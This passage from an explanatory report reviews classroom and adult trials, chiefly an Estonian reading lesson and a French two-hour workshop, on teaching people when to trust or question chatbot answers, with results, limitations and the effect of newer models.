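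Pupils who had read it reported knowing more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it. They did not report knowing significantly more about its limits, perhaps because they had already heard that it makes mistakes. Although they felt better informed, they were, if anything, worse at choosing among its answers, which is the opposite of what a teacher would hope for from teaching pupils how the system works.

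The puzzles gave pupils no way to say that they did not know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice that was usually wrong nearly eliminated participants' use of an "I don't know" option across five experiments. When nothing was at stake, participants with the advice answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right, and they were more confident. It is useful for a pupil to recognise when neither she nor the chatbot has a good answer, but a choice between accepting and rejecting the chatbot's answer does not record this.

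### Two hours of explanation and practice in France

In the French trial, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Olivier Clerc and colleagues tested a longer lesson in which pupils used a chatbot themselves. The pupils were aged 13 to 15 and all attended the same middle school.

The two-hour workshop began by explaining how language models generate text, why their answers can be wrong or incomplete, and why even a fluent answer needs checking. The class then discussed common faults in chatbots' replies. In small groups, pupils received a goal and a first prompt, predicted whether the prompt would work, tried it, judged the reply and revised the prompt if necessary. None of these exercises used the later science problems.

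Two days after the workshop, pupils had 90 minutes to solve six science problems with a chatbot. The problems were on paper, so pupils could not paste them into the chatbot. Each sheet suggested a prompt. Three of the prompts contained the details the chatbot needed and three left out something important, but pupils did not know this. They could use the suggested prompt or write their own, and they rated each reply. They could then ask more questions before writing an answer in their own words. A comparison group did the same session without attending the workshop.

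| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Used a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Used a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score (out of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one for good prompts. The gap between pupils' use of good and poor prompts was 23 percentage points with the workshop and 12.5 without it. With the workshop, pupils showed more doubt where it was warranted and little more elsewhere, a pattern the Estonian text did not produce.

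But when Clerc and colleagues tested whether the workshop reduced the use of poor prompts more than the use of good ones, the difference was not statistically significant. Pupils scored higher after the workshop on a separate measure of how well they told the two kinds of prompt apart, but that increase was not significant either. So the workshop made pupils less willing to use a suggested prompt, but it is unclear whether it made them more selective.

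The result for follow-up questions is clearer. Among pupils who had used a poor prompt, those from the workshop were about twice as likely as the comparison group to ask a follow-up question. Workshop pupils also distinguished more sharply between replies to good and poor prompts when judging whether a reply was correct. The difference in odds was about two and a half times as large as in the comparison group.

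The practice may have made doubt less harmful to pupils' scores. In the comparison group, pupils who replaced a good prompt with their own scored about 4 points out of 20 lower than when they used the one on the sheet. Pupils from the workshop showed no such drop. Pupils chose which prompts to replace, so this is weaker evidence than a random comparison. Still, the Estonian pupils who rejected ChatGPT's solutions had to solve a hard puzzle alone, while the French pupils had spent part of the workshop practising what to do next.

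### Using a prompt is different from believing an answer

The drop from 66.7% to 51.5% does not mean that over-reliance fell by 15 percentage points. A pupil may use a suggested prompt and still disbelieve the reply, or write an excellent question and then copy down a false answer.

In an earlier study by some of the same team, *The Illusion of Understanding*, Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025) gave similar problems to 63 French pupils aged 14 to 15 who had not attended a workshop. Pupils used 75.9% of the suggested prompts they had judged inefficient and 84.9% of those they had judged efficient, so the use of a prompt can be a poor guide to what a pupil thinks of it. Much of what looked like misplaced trust may have been a wish to save effort. Clerc and colleagues suggest that their workshop did more to help pupils act on the problems they noticed than to help them notice problems.

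Pupils' judgements of replies come closer to measuring answer trust, but the researchers designed the poor prompts to produce generic or incomplete replies. A pupil who recognises that a reply about photosynthesis is too vague for her homework may still not notice that a precise, fluent reply is false. Clerc and colleagues note that neither the workshop nor their measures covered checking facts against outside sources.

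Practice in prompting could even encourage over-reliance if pupils conclude that a good question guarantees a good answer. In interviews for *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots*, many Chinese pupils blamed wrong answers on how they had used the chatbot rather than on its unreliability, and tried to improve their prompts. Better prompts often help, but a chatbot can still answer a clear question wrongly. To test whether the French pupils had learned this, researchers would have to give them false replies to good prompts.

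### Missing pupils and uneven groups

The French school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. The groups gave similar answers to a questionnaire about AI beforehand, but the researchers had no measure of how good the pupils were at science. The statistical tests accounted for each pupil giving several answers, but not for similarities between pupils in the same class. The 40 comparison pupils may have come from as few as two classes, in which case one unusually able or distracted class could have changed the results.

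Absences made the comparison less reliable. Of the 162 pupils who began, 27 attended the workshop but missed the test, more than a fifth of the workshop group. Another 19 did not finish all six problems. Scheduling at the end of the school year caused the absences, but pupils who still attend in the last weeks may be more conscientious than those who don't.

The comparison pupils also received no alternative lesson. The workshop pupils had recently spent two hours revising prompts and could have guessed that the researchers wanted them to do it again. The test came only two days after the workshop, so nobody knows whether the habits lasted until the next school year.

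As a secondary measure, pupils who attended the French workshop rated their trust in ChatGPT, their attitude to it and four other matters before and after. None of the six ratings changed by more than chance could explain once the researchers had corrected for the number of tests, and the ratings did not predict pupils' behaviour or scores. This matters for the surveys and Alexa workshops described earlier, because a study that relied on ratings would have missed the change in behaviour.

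### Why the two trials disagree

The trials differed in too many ways to show that practising with a chatbot works and reading about one doesn't.

| | Estonia | France |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 36, aged 18 to 19 | 116, aged 13 to 15 |
| Assignment | By chance, pupil by pupil | By timetable, class by class |
| Lesson | About four minutes of reading | Two hours in class |
| Practice | None | Judging replies and revising prompts |
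| Time before the test | None | Two days |
| Chatbot in the test | Screenshots | Live |
| Main choice | Whether to use an answer | Whether to use a suggested prompt |

The French lesson lasted nearly 30 times as long, which could explain its effect even if practice contributed nothing. The French pupils were also about four years younger and had probably read less about chatbots' mistakes. In addition, the French test rewarded pupils for using what the workshop had taught. The Estonian pupils had read that they should ask a question several times and request the reasoning, but they could do neither with a screenshot. If they had taken the puzzle test after a two-hour workshop, they might still have rejected many right solutions.

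Neither trial isolates the effect of teaching pupils how chatbots work. Only a few paragraphs of the Estonian text explained how ChatGPT generates words, and the rest covered prompts, errors and tips. In France, every pupil who heard the explanation also did the exercises. Separating the effect of the explanation from that of the exercises would require a four-group trial like the one proposed for news lessons.

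### Trials with adults

Earlier trials with adults were more encouraging. Puppart and Aru cite Chiang and Yin (2021), in which over-reliance fell after a short text warned participants that an AI system performed worse on unfamiliar data. They also cite Morrill and Noetel (2023), who found that a five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. But the systems in such experiments were often simulated, and people may treat a well-known chatbot differently.

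Unlike a list of ChatGPT's general faults, a warning about unfamiliar data gives people a way to sort good advice from bad, as long as they can recognise unfamiliar cases. A later Australian trial also linked its advice to a distinction people could apply, between higher-risk and lower-risk health questions. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues randomly assigned adults without a university education to an animation, a set of images or neither. Those who saw either version were afterwards less inclined to ask ChatGPT about higher-risk problems. On a five-point scale, their intention averaged 2.42 after the animation and 2.69 after the images, compared with 3.12 in the comparison group. Their intention to ask about lower-risk problems did not change.

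This looks like selective caution, although participants only reported what they intended to do and had no right or wrong answers to judge. Ayre and colleagues also found that overall trust in ChatGPT was lower after the images (2.84) and the animation (2.58) than in the comparison group (3.17). On their own, these ratings could be mistaken for a sign of general doubt.

Averages can also hide very different reactions. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that encountering invented answers had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. After looking at an example, one participant wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure." Pupils in a class that watches a chatbot fail may show all three reactions.

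To decide whether to take advice, people also need to know how good they are at the task themselves. *Knowing about knowing* reports that people who overestimated their own performance tended to rely too little on an AI system. A tutorial that corrected their self-assessment helped them rely on it more appropriately, but it could make reliance less appropriate among people who had underestimated themselves. The Estonian pupils who rejected solutions and then did little better than guessing may have needed a lesson about how well they solve puzzles as much as one about ChatGPT.

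### Newer trials in schools and colleges

Few newer school studies measure reliance. *Learning to Use AI for Learning* describes a prompt-writing course that researchers tried in 11 secondary classrooms. They measured how well pupils wrote prompts and how confident the pupils felt, but not whether pupils accepted wrong answers.

A larger trial with older students used a better test. *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (Xiong, 2026) is a registered study of 480 vocational-college students in Chongqing, China. It randomly assigned 24 classes to four groups: one used AI, one learned a step-by-step decision procedure, one did both and one did neither. The students had four weekly sessions of 45 minutes. The two groups that had used AI later judged ten pieces of AI advice, some correct and others with faults such as a factual error or a missing constraint. A response counted as appropriate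 only if the student treated the advice properly, reached a suitable judgement and, where required, explained why.

Xiong has not published the results. He registered the trial only after it had finished, which makes it harder to confirm that he chose the main measures in advance. More students dropped out of the group that only used AI, where 103 of 120 took the test of advice, compared with 114 of 120 in the group that also learned the procedure. The trial is about teaching students how to decide, so even a clear result would not show whether they benefit from learning how a chatbot works.

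### Better chatbots since the trials

The Estonian screenshots came from GPT-4o, and the French pupils mostly used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version. Both models are now far behind the best. Leading chatbots can now solve puzzles written for 13-year-olds, and the claim that ChatGPT fails at simple maths is out of date. The 95% illustration is therefore closer to what pupils experience now than the test in which half the solutions were wrong.

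The Estonian results still hold as chatbots improve. The pupils responded to fixed solutions, some right and some wrong, and a researcher could run the same test with errors from a current model. Those errors would probably be harder to spot than an object with a negative weight, so pupils could over-rely on wrong answers more. Pupils used to more accurate chatbots might also begin the test with more trust.

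The French results may change more, since newer chatbots are better at guessing what a vague question means and at asking for missing details. But a chatbot can't use a fact that appears only on the pupil's sheet of paper, so some poor prompts would still produce poor answers.

Accurate advice does not guarantee a right answer either. In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues studied 315 conversations in which college students who had little experience with ChatGPT used it during quizzes. In 66 of the conversations, students followed correct guidance and still got the answer wrong, while in 65 they followed it and got the answer right. A test in which pupils only accept or reject a finished answer cannot detect this kind of failure.

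Greater accuracy also makes reliance harder to measure in ordinary schoolwork. The Estonian test included four wrong answers in eight puzzles, but a pupil using a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time would need to see about 80 answers to get that many wrong ones.
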